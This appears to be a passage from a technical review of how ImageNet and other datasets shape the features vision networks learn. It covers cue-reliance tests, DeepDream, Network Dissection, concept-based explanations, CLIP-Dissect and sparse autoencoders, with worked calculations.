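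### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Because weakening a cue requires no style transfer, Burgert and colleagues could run the same test on other kinds of image. They used ResNet-50 with five datasets from each of three fields. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they calculated

relative accuracy = (A(altered) − A(chance)) / (A(original) − A(chance)),

where A is accuracy and A(chance) is the accuracy of guessing. The result is 1 if the alteration does no harm and 0 if it reduces the network to guessing.

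On everyday photographs, including ImageNet and sets of pets and flowers, disrupting shape reduced performance most. Medical networks depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in skin photographs and stained tissue, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture caused moderate losses on tissue slides and blood cells but small ones on skin and retina images. On satellite and aerial images, it caused large losses in all five datasets. Many of their classes, such as farmland and residential areas, have a typical pattern but no typical outline.

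The medical and satellite networks had no ImageNet pretraining, so these differences come from the images and tasks. A cue that matters for naming objects in ImageNet may matter much less for recognizing a type of land. Claims that vision networks rely on shape, or that they rely on texture, are too general.

The team also repeated the satellite tests with networks pretrained on ImageNet. These lost up to 20% less accuracy than networks without pretraining when texture or colour was weakened, and up to 7% more when shape was disrupted. One would expect the opposite if ImageNet left networks with a lasting preference for texture. The effects on medical images were mixed, and pretraining increased the dependence on texture for tissue slides. The team did not compare ImageNet with another pretraining set, so pretraining on any large collection of photographs might produce the same shift.

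### Backgrounds

An object's surroundings can also help to identify it. Hermann and colleagues note that earlier work found networks far better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures with the main object removed. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues separated objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet pictures and recombined them. Networks did better than chance on the backgrounds alone, and they often misclassified objects they could otherwise recognize when the background was misleading. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background.

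*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) looked for such dependence class by class. Singla and Feizi used heatmaps to show what activated the units most important to each class, and asked workers whether it was part of the object or only accompanied it. They found that several popular ImageNet networks relied heavily on accompanying features. Neither project tested networks trained on other collections, so neither can show whether ImageNet is unusual in this respect.

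### Objects without their usual neighbours

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested a much wider range of networks on photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. They first measured how strongly each pair of objects tends to appear together, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

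where p(i) is the share of photographs that contain object i and p(i, j) the share that contain both. The value is 0 if the objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose toasters appear in 1% of photographs, microwaves in 2% and both in 0.5%. Chance would put them together in only 0.02%, so the ratio is 25 and the NPMI is 3.22 / 5.30 = 0.61.

For each kind of object, the team compared photographs showing it among its most typical neighbours with photographs showing it among its least typical ones. Scores were lower with atypical neighbours in all five families of networks, which included object detectors, self-supervised networks and image-text models. The gaps ranged from 5.4 points for one version of a detector called Co-DINO to 11.0 for OpenCLIP. The families use different scoring measures, so these gaps don't show which family depends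 most on context. Within the image-text family, OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion images, had a larger gap than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million and had a gap of 9.5 points.

Objects among unusual neighbours might also be smaller or harder to see, so the photographs alone aren't enough to show that context caused the gaps. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes with controlled combinations of objects. They fine-tuned the self-supervised network DINOv3 on COCO and tested it on these scenes. As the number of neighbours rose from zero to four, its score fell from 91.3 to 88.6 with typical neighbours and from 92.0 to 48.0 with atypical ones.

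In an earlier version of the set, people found the main object 98.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 97.3% of the time among things that never accompany it in COCO. DINOv3 dropped from 98.0% to 67.0%. Poor rendering is unlikely to explain that drop, since people had almost no trouble with such scenes.

Pasting extra objects into DINOv3's training pictures raised its score on scenes with never-seen combinations from 62.6 to 95.0. On real photographs, the gap between typical and atypical combinations shrank only from 5.5 to 4.1 points.

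CLIP and OpenCLIP also relied on context, although they learned from captions without ImageNet's class list, so this reliance is not unique to ImageNet. Any large collection of photographs will contain objects that regularly appear together, as toasters and microwaves do in real kitchens. ImageNet can still determine which associations a network learns, such as the one between tench and the hands in its pictures of them. The study did not compare an ordinary ImageNet classifier with otherwise similar networks trained on other photographs, so it can't show whether ImageNet makes reliance on context stronger or weaker.

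Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, made a more controlled comparison for a cue that people can hardly see, the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. They found a weak association between compression settings and class labels in both collections (0.047 for ImageNet and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k, on a scale from 0 to 1), but networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to such traces.

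The team then recompressed ImageNet's training pictures to strengthen or remove the association. When the association was stronger, ResNet-50's features contained more information about compression, and differences in compression caused wrong predictions more often. Similarly, in networks trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, camera traces interfered most where they were most closely tied to the subject of the picture.

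## What has been found inside trained networks

Testing a network on altered pictures shows which cues its predictions depend on, but not how it represents them. To find out, researchers have examined the layers and units of trained networks directly.

### DeepDream

The DeepDream pictures, in which clouds turn into dogs and birds, were an early and very public result of this work. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka explained how they made the pictures in *Inceptionism* (2015).

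The user picks a starting picture and one layer of a trained network. A program runs the picture through the network and measures A, the overall strength of the layer's response. It then calculates how A would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and shifts all the pixels in the direction that raises A:

new picture = old picture + η × ∂A/∂x,

where x stands for the pixel values and η is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, implements this step in code.

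The program repeats the step many times. If part of a cloud looks a little like a bird, the first step makes it look more like one. The layer then responds more strongly to the bird, so the next step increases the resemblance again, until a detailed bird appears. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produce whole objects or mixtures of them, such as a "pig-snail" and a "dog-fish".

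Mordvintsev and colleagues said that animals appear in DeepDream images because the network was trained mostly on pictures of animals. According to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, the network was Inception (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet, and the dogs appear because ImageNet contains so many pictures of them.

The number of classes doesn't fully explain why dogs appear so often in DeepDream pictures, though. Living things are a minority of ImageNet's classes, yet the many household objects rarely show up in these pictures. According to the essay, this may be because household objects look too different from one another. All birds have eyes and beaks, but a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella have little in common. By the same reasoning, a snout detector can help a network recognize 120 dog breeds, while a detector for saxophone keys helps with very few classes.

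### Dreams of places and cars

Mordvintsev and colleagues also used a version of GoogLeNet trained on Places, the collection of scenes. They started from random noise, so that no photograph could influence the shapes, and the pictures filled with architectural forms. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* shows later pictures made with networks trained on places and on cars, in which other structures replace the familiar dogs.

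A network of the same design produced buildings after training on Places, so the dogs don't come from the DeepDream procedure or the network's design. The comparison can't show whether ImageNet's photographs or its breed labels were responsible, because Places differs from ImageNet in both its photographs and its labels.

The pictures are also a poor guide to how many of a network's features concern dogs. Repeating the step exaggerates small differences, so a layer that responds slightly more to dogs than to anything else can produce a picture full of them. The starting picture also affects the result, since horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. In *DeepDream* (2015), the follow-up post that released the code, Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that users choose the layer, the number of repetitions and the amount of zoom. People could try many settings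 and publish the most striking results.

Applying a similar procedure to one class can reveal something more specific about the training data. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells, the pictures also showed muscular arms attached to them. The researchers guessed that every dumbbell in the training pictures had an arm holding it, but they did not report checking.

DeepDream usually amplifies the response of a whole layer. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) contrasts this with later work that can show what individual neurons do.

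### Matching units to concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced impressions from looking at pictures with a measurement they could repeat on thousands of units. They assembled a set of images called Broden from several existing collections, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the images have labels for individual pixels, so the set records which pixels belong to a dog and which to the grass around it.

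For each unit, the researchers found the response level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images. They treated the areas above this level as the unit's active region and compared it with the region that each concept covers. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region),

with both counts added up over the relevant images. Suppose a unit is active on 40,000 pixels, dogs cover 100,000 pixels, and 20,000 pixels belong to both regions. The two regions together cover 40,000 + 100,000 − 20,000 = 120,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 120,000 = 0.17.

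Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they used the one with the highest IoU. The unit in the example would easily count as a dog detector, although half of its active region lies outside dogs.

The threshold is low. If the active region and the concept each cover 100,000 pixels, an overlap of about 7,700 pixels is enough. But a much higher threshold would exclude some good detectors, because the active region is small by definition. If sky covered 15% of all pixels, a unit active only on sky would score about 0.5 / 15 = 0.033, which is below even the existing threshold.

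Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these units can fairly be called object detectors. They examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet networks trained on ImageNet or Places, and found that the units missed many pictures of their object and responded to many pictures without it. A "dog detector" is therefore a unit whose strongest responses overlap with dogs more than with other labelled concepts, and it may be quite unreliable for deciding whether a picture contains a dog.

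Human raters gave the automatic labels moderate support. Bau and colleagues showed raters the image patches that most excited units in an AlexNet trained on Places. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted. For these units, raters accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and the human-written one 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns.

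### Detectors after training on ImageNet and on Places

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two network designs, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places.

| Network | Training set | Units that detect objects | Different objects detected | Most common detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
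| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | Dog |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | Water |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | Dog |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | Airplane |

Dog detectors were the most common kind in both networks trained on ImageNet, but not in either network trained on Places. This is what one would expect if the training set determines which objects get the most units, and it supports the view that DeepDream produced dogs because its network was trained on ImageNet.

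Training on Places also produced detectors for a wider range of objects. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of many objects, so detecting beds and lamps helps a network recognize a bedroom. The effect on the total number of detectors was less consistent, since AlexNet had more after training on Places but ResNet had more after training on ImageNet.

However, networks trained on Places, a dataset whose labels all name scenes, can also contain dog detectors, as examples from Bau and colleagues show. Finding one dog detector in a network is therefore little evidence of what it was trained on. The number of units that respond to dogs is a better sign of training on ImageNet.

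Like the DeepDream pictures, the comparison can't separate the effect of the photographs from that of the labels. Places also has far fewer classes than ImageNet (365 or 205, depending on the version). Broden's list of concepts could also favour Places. Many of its labels come from collections of scenes, and its researchers acknowledge that a unit for something very specific can score poorly on the broader concept. A unit that responds only to the folded ears of certain terriers might count as a general "ear" or "dog" detector, or not count at all. The choice of labelled images can also change a unit's label.

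The number of detectors also doesn't measure how much a network has learned. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with random mixtures of one another, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%, yet a later layer could undo the rotation and make exactly the same predictions as before. A network with few dog detectors may therefore still represent dogs well through combinations of units.

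Other training choices can change the counts. Adding batch normalization, a common step that rescales a layer's responses during training, greatly reduced the number of concepts detected in AlexNet, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. Comparisons of detector counts are therefore most informative between networks with the same design and training procedure.

### Training without class labels

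Bau and colleagues also examined versions of AlexNet trained without human labels on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, adding colour to grey pictures, and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and all of them detected far fewer concepts than networks trained on ImageNet or Places.

The slides for a talk on this work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, include scores for some individual units. In the AlexNet trained on Places, one unit matched cars with an IoU of 0.13 and another matched roads with 0.15. In the network trained to predict sounds, a car unit scored 0.063. The network trained to add colour had a unit that matched a banded texture with 0.13, but its units for trees and heads scored 0.039 and 0.038, just below the threshold.

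The task affected which detectors appeared. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors because it received only grey pictures. The sound network had some units for people and cars, which make recognizable noises.

This suggests that class labels encourage networks to develop units for nameable objects. The comparison is inexact because some of the tasks used video instead of photographs. The tasks were also early forms of self-supervised training, so the results may not apply to newer methods such as DINOv2.

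A network trained on captions can develop object detectors without any class list. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to help write captions for photographs from COCO. The network developed many object detectors in its last convolutional layer. Captions name objects and describe how they relate, so they give a network some of the same information as labels.

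CLIP, which learned from a far larger collection of images and captions, has different kinds of units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". Other units respond to particular famous people, regions of the world or emotions. Few of these subjects match a class in ImageNet.

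Responding to written words also makes CLIP easy to mislead. When Goh and colleagues attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP shows that other training can produce units very different from those in ImageNet networks, but its images, training task and amount of data all differ from those of a typical ImageNet network. Goh and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these differences, and their examples do not show whether CLIP has fewer units for dogs.

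### Units that change during further training

Retraining a network on another dataset gives more direct evidence, because researchers can follow the same unit from one dataset to the next. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. They also took a network trained on Places and continued training it on ImageNet.

In the network trained first on ImageNet and then on Places, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Two other dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in the pasture and corral scenes in Places. In the network trained in the opposite order, several units became dog detectors, including one that had responded to hair.

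A unit's new concept often looked somewhat like its old one. Of the 117 units in the last convolutional layer that changed concept between ImageNet and Places, 47 still responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture and 18 to similar colours. The white dogs and waterfalls are an example. Only eight had no clear similarity between their old and new concepts.

The other 139 units, or 54%, kept the same concept throughout, as did 53% in the opposite direction. A network adapted from ImageNet to a new task may therefore keep many of the concepts it learned on ImageNet, although the new task might have produced some of them anyway.

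These experiments show that changing the training set can create or remove dog detectors in the same network, but again they don't show whether the pictures or the class list is responsible.

### Groups of similar classes

ImageNet's labels do not indicate that a whippet is more like a greyhound than like a teapot. Alsallakh and colleagues recorded which classes networks confused, looking for signs that the networks learn such similarities anyway.

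A confusion matrix is a table that counts pictures by their correct class (rows) and the class a network predicted (columns). In one such matrix, with similar classes placed next to each other, more than 98% of the mistakes fell into two large blocks, one for natural things and one for man-made things. If the networks had made their mistakes at random, only about half would have fallen into these blocks. Each block also contained smaller blocks of classes that the networks often confused. The arrangement closely followed the WordNet hierarchy, although none of the networks had used it in training.

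These groups probably arise because the things in them look alike. A network trained without the hierarchy could still confuse one spaniel with another. The groups are also consistent with the finding that networks trained on ImageNet stop well short of full neural collapse.

Units in GoogLeNet responded to groups such as birds, mammals and insects by a combination of shape and pose, while backgrounds helped identify fish and geological formations. No unit clearly separated "devices" from everything else, probably because devices vary so much in appearance. The essay on DeepDream gives a similar reason for the scarcity of household objects.

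Classes in different branches of the hierarchy can also share features. Some units that responded strongly to wheeled vehicles also responded to mammals, apparently because of similar poses. In one intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, the units most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects, dotted objects, bumpy surfaces and natural objects with a triangular outline. Unripe strawberries did not activate the unit for red objects, and the network often misclassified them.

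Alsallakh and colleagues also tested whether information about the groups would help during training. They added branches to AlexNet that had to sort pictures into broad groups at earlier layers, and removed the branches after training. The top-5 error fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. ImageNet's plain list of classes therefore seems to leave out information that AlexNet could use.

Networks also learn which members of a class are typical. *What is the doggest dog?* (2025) compared 42 networks trained on ImageNet, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids of the two. The networks largely agreed with one another, and with people, about which pictures were good examples of everyday categories.

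Agreement among such different designs makes it less likely that a network's design determines typicality. But all 42 networks were trained on ImageNet, so they could agree because they learned from the same pictures. The networks' match with human judgements doesn't rule this out, because ImageNet's workers tended to keep pictures they found easy to recognize. Networks trained on a more varied collection, such as LAIONet, would make a better comparison.

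### Early and late layers

A network's early and late layers detect different kinds of features. In the AlexNet trained on Places, people gave accepted descriptions to 57 units in the first layer, and 55 of those units responded to colours or textures. In the last convolutional layer, 151 of the 194 described units responded to objects, parts of objects or scenes. Bau and colleagues found the same progression in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

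Alsallakh and colleagues similarly found that no unit in an early layer of GoogLeNet responded specifically to wheeled vehicles, but some units in a later layer did. Early features could still separate broad groups of classes almost as well as the network's final output. Response patterns in the early layers changed little after the first two passes through the training data, while the later layers continued to develop.

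In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at InceptionV1, the network behind DeepDream. They examined individual units and traced the weights between them to see how each layer builds its features from those of the layer before. They call these chains of connected features circuits.

Olah and colleagues found units in the early layers that respond to curves in particular orientations. They also found curve detectors in other network designs and in networks trained on the Places dataset. This suggests that many kinds of photograph lead to the same early features, but they presented this as a hypothesis because they had compared only a few features across networks.

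The later layers of InceptionV1 contain detectors for dogs' heads. One group of units responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and both feed into units that respond to heads facing either way. ImageNet's classes include 120 dog breeds, so one would expect a network trained on them to develop elaborate detectors for dogs, but the study that found these units did not retrain the network without those classes.

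*Zoom In* also shows how the name of a unit can mislead. A car detector in one layer passes its signal to several units in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that excite these units most might call them dog detectors and miss their role in recognizing cars.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed how features become specific to classes in a small transformer they trained on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into separate features, and counted a feature as class-specific if its response to one class was more than twice its response to any other.

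Class-specific features rose from 70 of the 825 examined (8%) after the first pass to 461 of 1,406 (33%) after the last. Another 42 features responded to small groups of related classes. Features in deeper layers also stabilized earlier and more firmly than those in shallow layers. In the study of convolutional networks, the early layers stabilized first, although the two studies measured different things.

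Järve and colleagues also trained the same design on a smaller set made from ImageNet, with ten broad classes. In this network, features in the early layers responded to a wide mixture of classes, as expected. In the network with 1,000 classes, features in the late layers were less selective than those in the early layers. The researchers suspect that their method caused this difference, because it allowed only 960 features per layer, too few for each class to have its own. The two training sets also differed greatly in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of finer labels.

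These findings and the transfer experiments on AlexNet, in which the last layers transferred worst to new classes, suggest that ImageNet's influence is clearest in the late layers. Dog-head detectors appear there, and the mix of object detectors changes most visibly when Places replaces ImageNet. ImageNet may also have a weaker influence on the early layers that nobody has noticed. Two networks can both have curve detectors but differ in how many they have or how those detectors respond to curves. Because ImageNet and Places both consist of ordinary photographs, comparing networks trained on them cannot show what early layers would learn from very different images.

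## Concept explanations when the probe images change

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same trained network with two probe datasets to see how much the images alone affect the explanation.

### One network, two probe datasets

The network was a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a version of Places, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are parts of Broden, the labelled collection used in Network Dissection. Neither comes from ImageNet, but the same problem can arise with any probe images.

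Ramaswamy and colleagues compared three methods. The simplest, Baseline, is trained to predict the network's output from a list of the concepts in each image. It learns a weight for each concept, and the concepts with the largest weights form the explanation. With probe images from ADE20k, the explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With probe images from Pascal, it was plaything and road. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. Someone who saw only the Pascal list might think that the network uses dogs to identify corn fields.

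They then applied Network Dissection to 123 units near the end of the network. According to the paper's main text, 60 of them received very different labels from the two datasets. Some examples, with overlap scores in brackets:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 318 | Computer (0.079) | TV (0.251) |
| 384 | Washer (0.043) | Bicycle (0.201) |
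| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |

The paper's appendix counts 69 units with very different labels instead of 60. It includes some fairly mild differences, such as "car" against "bus" and "sea" against "boat", so the total depends on how different two labels must be to count. By either count, about half the units got a very different label when the probe images changed.

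The third method was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find the vector for "chair", a researcher trains a simple classifier on the network's features to separate pictures with chairs from pictures without them. The classifier's weights give a direction in feature space, and moving a picture's features in that direction should make them more chair-like. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one vector from each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the two, which would be 1 if they had the same direction.

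The average cosine similarity is 0.078 in the paper's text but 0.087 in one of its tables. The 32 values in the appendix average 0.0875, so the table is probably right. The highest value was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the value for "rock" was slightly negative. Two random directions in this network's 512-dimensional feature space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so many of the pairs were barely more alike than would be expected by chance.

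The vectors still worked well on their own datasets, where the classifiers averaged 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation 100. Low similarity between the vectors therefore doesn't mean the classifiers failed to learn the concepts. When many features vary together, quite different sets of weights can separate the same pictures, so two random halves of ADE20k might also have given different vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the choice of dataset.

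### How one unit gets two labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pictures of the same type of scene differ too. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the probe images can change a unit's label. Suppose a unit responds to anything shaggy, whether a dog or a rug. One probe dataset consists mostly of living rooms and the other mostly of pets, and each has 10 million pixels. The unit's active region, the strongest 0.5% of its responses, is 50,000 pixels in each dataset.

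In the living rooms, rugs cover 200,000 pixels and dogs cover 10,000. The unit is active on a fifth of each, or 40,000 pixels of rug and 2,000 pixels of dog, and the other 8,000 active pixels lie elsewhere. The overlap scores are

IoU(rug) = 40,000 / (50,000 + 200,000 − 40,000) = 0.19,

IoU(dog) = 2,000 / (50,000 + 10,000 − 2,000) = 0.03.

Network Dissection therefore labels the unit a rug detector. If the pet photographs have the same numbers but with dogs and rugs swapped, the label changes to dog detector. In each case the other concept falls below the threshold of 0.04, even though the unit responds equally to dogs and rugs.

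The example also weakens a check by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Some units respond to several unrelated things, so both labels could be correct for such a unit. To see whether this explained their result, they also scored each unit on the other dataset's label. Unit 239 scored 0.069 for pool tables and 0.011 for horses with ADE20k, but 0 for pool tables and 0.171 for horses with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both labels, and the researchers concluded that units with several meanings did not explain the result. But the shaggy unit would fail this check too, because a rare concept has little chance of passing the threshold.

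Differences in label names may also have affected the check. ADE20k has the labels "plane" and "autobus" where Pascal has "airplane" and "bus". Pascal's two names score 0 on ADE20k for every unit in the appendix's list, so ADE20k probably doesn't use them. Some of the 69 units may respond to several things, or to one broad property that neither dataset has a label for.

### Choosing better probe images

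Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probe images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they replaced the network's last layer and trained the new one on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The new layer's predictions matched the original's 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They matched 89.3% of the time in a similar test with bird photographs, where the probe and training images came from the same collection. The new layer could use all of the network's features, so an explanation limited to a few hundred named concepts should not match the network more often.

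Even when the probe images are similar, the labelled concepts may be unsuitable. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can recognize beds and uses them to recognize bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easier to learn than the classes they explain, using a score adjusted for how common each concept or class is. Broden's concepts were generally harder to learn, with a median score of 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of the concepts most important to its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

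This comparison favours the classes somewhat. All the scene network's layers were trained to tell scenes apart, whereas the concepts were learned by only a simple classifier on top of an already trained ImageNet network. Using features from a Places network instead made no significant difference. Still, if a network can barely detect bathtubs, they are a doubtful explanation of how it recognizes bathrooms, and the researchers recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They also recommend at most 32 concepts per explanation, because people found 71.7% of the concepts present in a picture when given a list of 8, but only 56.8% when given a list of 32.

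The advice about similar images implies probing an ImageNet-trained network with ImageNet. That works for finding out what the network learned to do with its training pictures. It works less well if a hospital has adapted the network to scans, since a unit that responds to fur in ImageNet must respond to something else in scans. The advice also rests on limited evidence, because Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on only one network. They note that few datasets have the necessary concept labels, which leaves researchers little choice of probe images.

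### Labelling units with ImageNet's pictures

A common way to explain a unit without concept labels is to run a large set of photographs, called probe images, through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) automated this in *CLIP-Dissect*, which uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each probe image. It then picks the word whose scores best match the unit's responses, giving weight only to the 100 images that activate the unit most. The probe images need no labels, so any image collection can be used.

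This made it easy to compare probe datasets. Oikarinen and Weng applied the method to the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit gives the score for one class, so its correct label is known. The candidate labels were the 1,000 class names.

| Probe images | Units labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training images | 46.2 |
| Broden | 70.5 |
| ImageNet validation images | 95.0 |
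| ImageNet validation images and Broden | 95.4 |

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet each supplied 50,000 images, so the number of images does not explain the gap between their scores. CIFAR-100's pictures are only 32 pixels wide and show different things from ImageNet's, and either difference could have lowered the score. The formula for matching words to units mattered even more than the images. With plain cosine similarity, the method labelled only 15.9% of the units correctly from ImageNet's pictures.

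The results support the advice to probe with images like the training data, at least for these units. But the test suits ImageNet unusually well, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of the correct answers. Oikarinen and Weng also chose some of the method's settings because they worked best on this layer. A unit in an earlier layer might respond to something that is rare in ImageNet, and there is no list of correct answers to check it against. When the researchers judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units, they rated about 65.5% a good match.

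A label can be right even if the probe images don't show the thing it names. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet the method correctly named 46 of the 118 units for dog breeds and 22 of the 59 for birds. It identified the units for two species of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, though anyone who looked only at the top pictures would have called these units dolphin or dinosaur detectors. Apparently CLIP and the ResNet ranked the same dolphins as most like herons. Network Dissection could not do this, since its overlap score is always zero for a concept missing from the images.

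### Synthetic images with an ImageNet prior

Feature visualization needs a way to keep its synthetic images from turning into noise. *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks* (Nguyen et al., 2016) introduced an influential method that uses a second network trained on ImageNet.

The second network, called a generator, learns to turn a feature vector y back into the picture x that produced it. Vitalab's summary of the paper (2018) lists three training goals. The generated picture G(y) should have pixels close to those of x, and it should produce similar features in another network. It should also look realistic, which the generator learns by training against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones.

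To visualize a unit, the program then searches for the vector y that maximizes

a(G(y)),

where a is the unit's response. Ordinary feature visualization changes the pixels directly, but here the program changes only y, so every picture it tries comes from the generator. The results look almost like photographs.

Visualizations made with a generator are also harder to interpret. Suppose a unit responds to any narrow snout, and the generator has learned from ImageNet to draw snouts as parts of dogs. The visualization will probably show a whole dog, with fur and ears that the unit ignores. The network may also have learned about dogs from ImageNet, but the generator would add the fur and ears even if it hadn't. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* has a section on whether the pictures reflect the neurons' preferences or the generator's prior.

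Nguyen and colleagues also report that the ImageNet generator, without retraining, generalized well to networks trained on other datasets and "somewhat well" to other network designs. This suggests that the generator can produce pictures of more than ImageNet's classes. ImageNet may still influence those pictures, because a recognizable picture can contain details that come from the generator. A more direct test would be to visualize the same unit with generators trained on different image collections. Since the unit stays the same, any detail that changed would have to come from the generator.

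### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept may be spread over many units, so many recent studies don't interpret units one at a time. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate these mixtures by describing a network's activity with more features than there are units, with only a few features active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activity of a finished one. Let x be the activity vector at one layer. A common version computes

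z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z(i)|.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each x from a few features. With a larger λ, fewer features are active.

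Training the autoencoder doesn't change the vision network's weights, but the choice of images can affect which features it finds. The autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and training favors those that reduce the error on many images. At least 12% of ImageNet's pictures contain dogs, while any one class makes up about 0.1%. If two features reduce the error equally when active, one that helps with all the dog pictures reduces the total error about 120 times as much as one that helps with a single class. An autoencoder trained on ImageNet should therefore devote many features to dogs, even when the vision network learned from other images. This prediction follows from the loss and still needs an experiment to confirm it.

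### Which images the autoencoders learn from

Researchers often use ImageNet as the source of probe images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* to study CLIP and DINOv2, neither of which was trained to predict ImageNet's classes. One feature they found in CLIP responds to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag.

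They found a similar feature in DINOv2 that also responded to their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it wasn't a reliable detector of Brazil. Here, checking against ImageNet corrected a label based on a few hand-picked pictures. The same check could just as easily hide a correct label, since a feature for something rare in ImageNet will still have some top-ranked ImageNet pictures.

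Other studies use small parts of ImageNet, such as Imagenette, a popular subset of ten easily distinguished classes. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports autoencoders trained on DINOv2's responses to Imagenette, with features for hands, faces, the fins of fish, the windows and stairs of churches, and the eyes, ears and snouts of dogs. Imagenette's classes include a fish (the tench), a church and a breed of dog, so the features closely follow the classes. The hands may come from the people in the tench pictures. DINOv2 can represent far more than this, but photographs from ten classes give the autoencoder little training signal for the rest.

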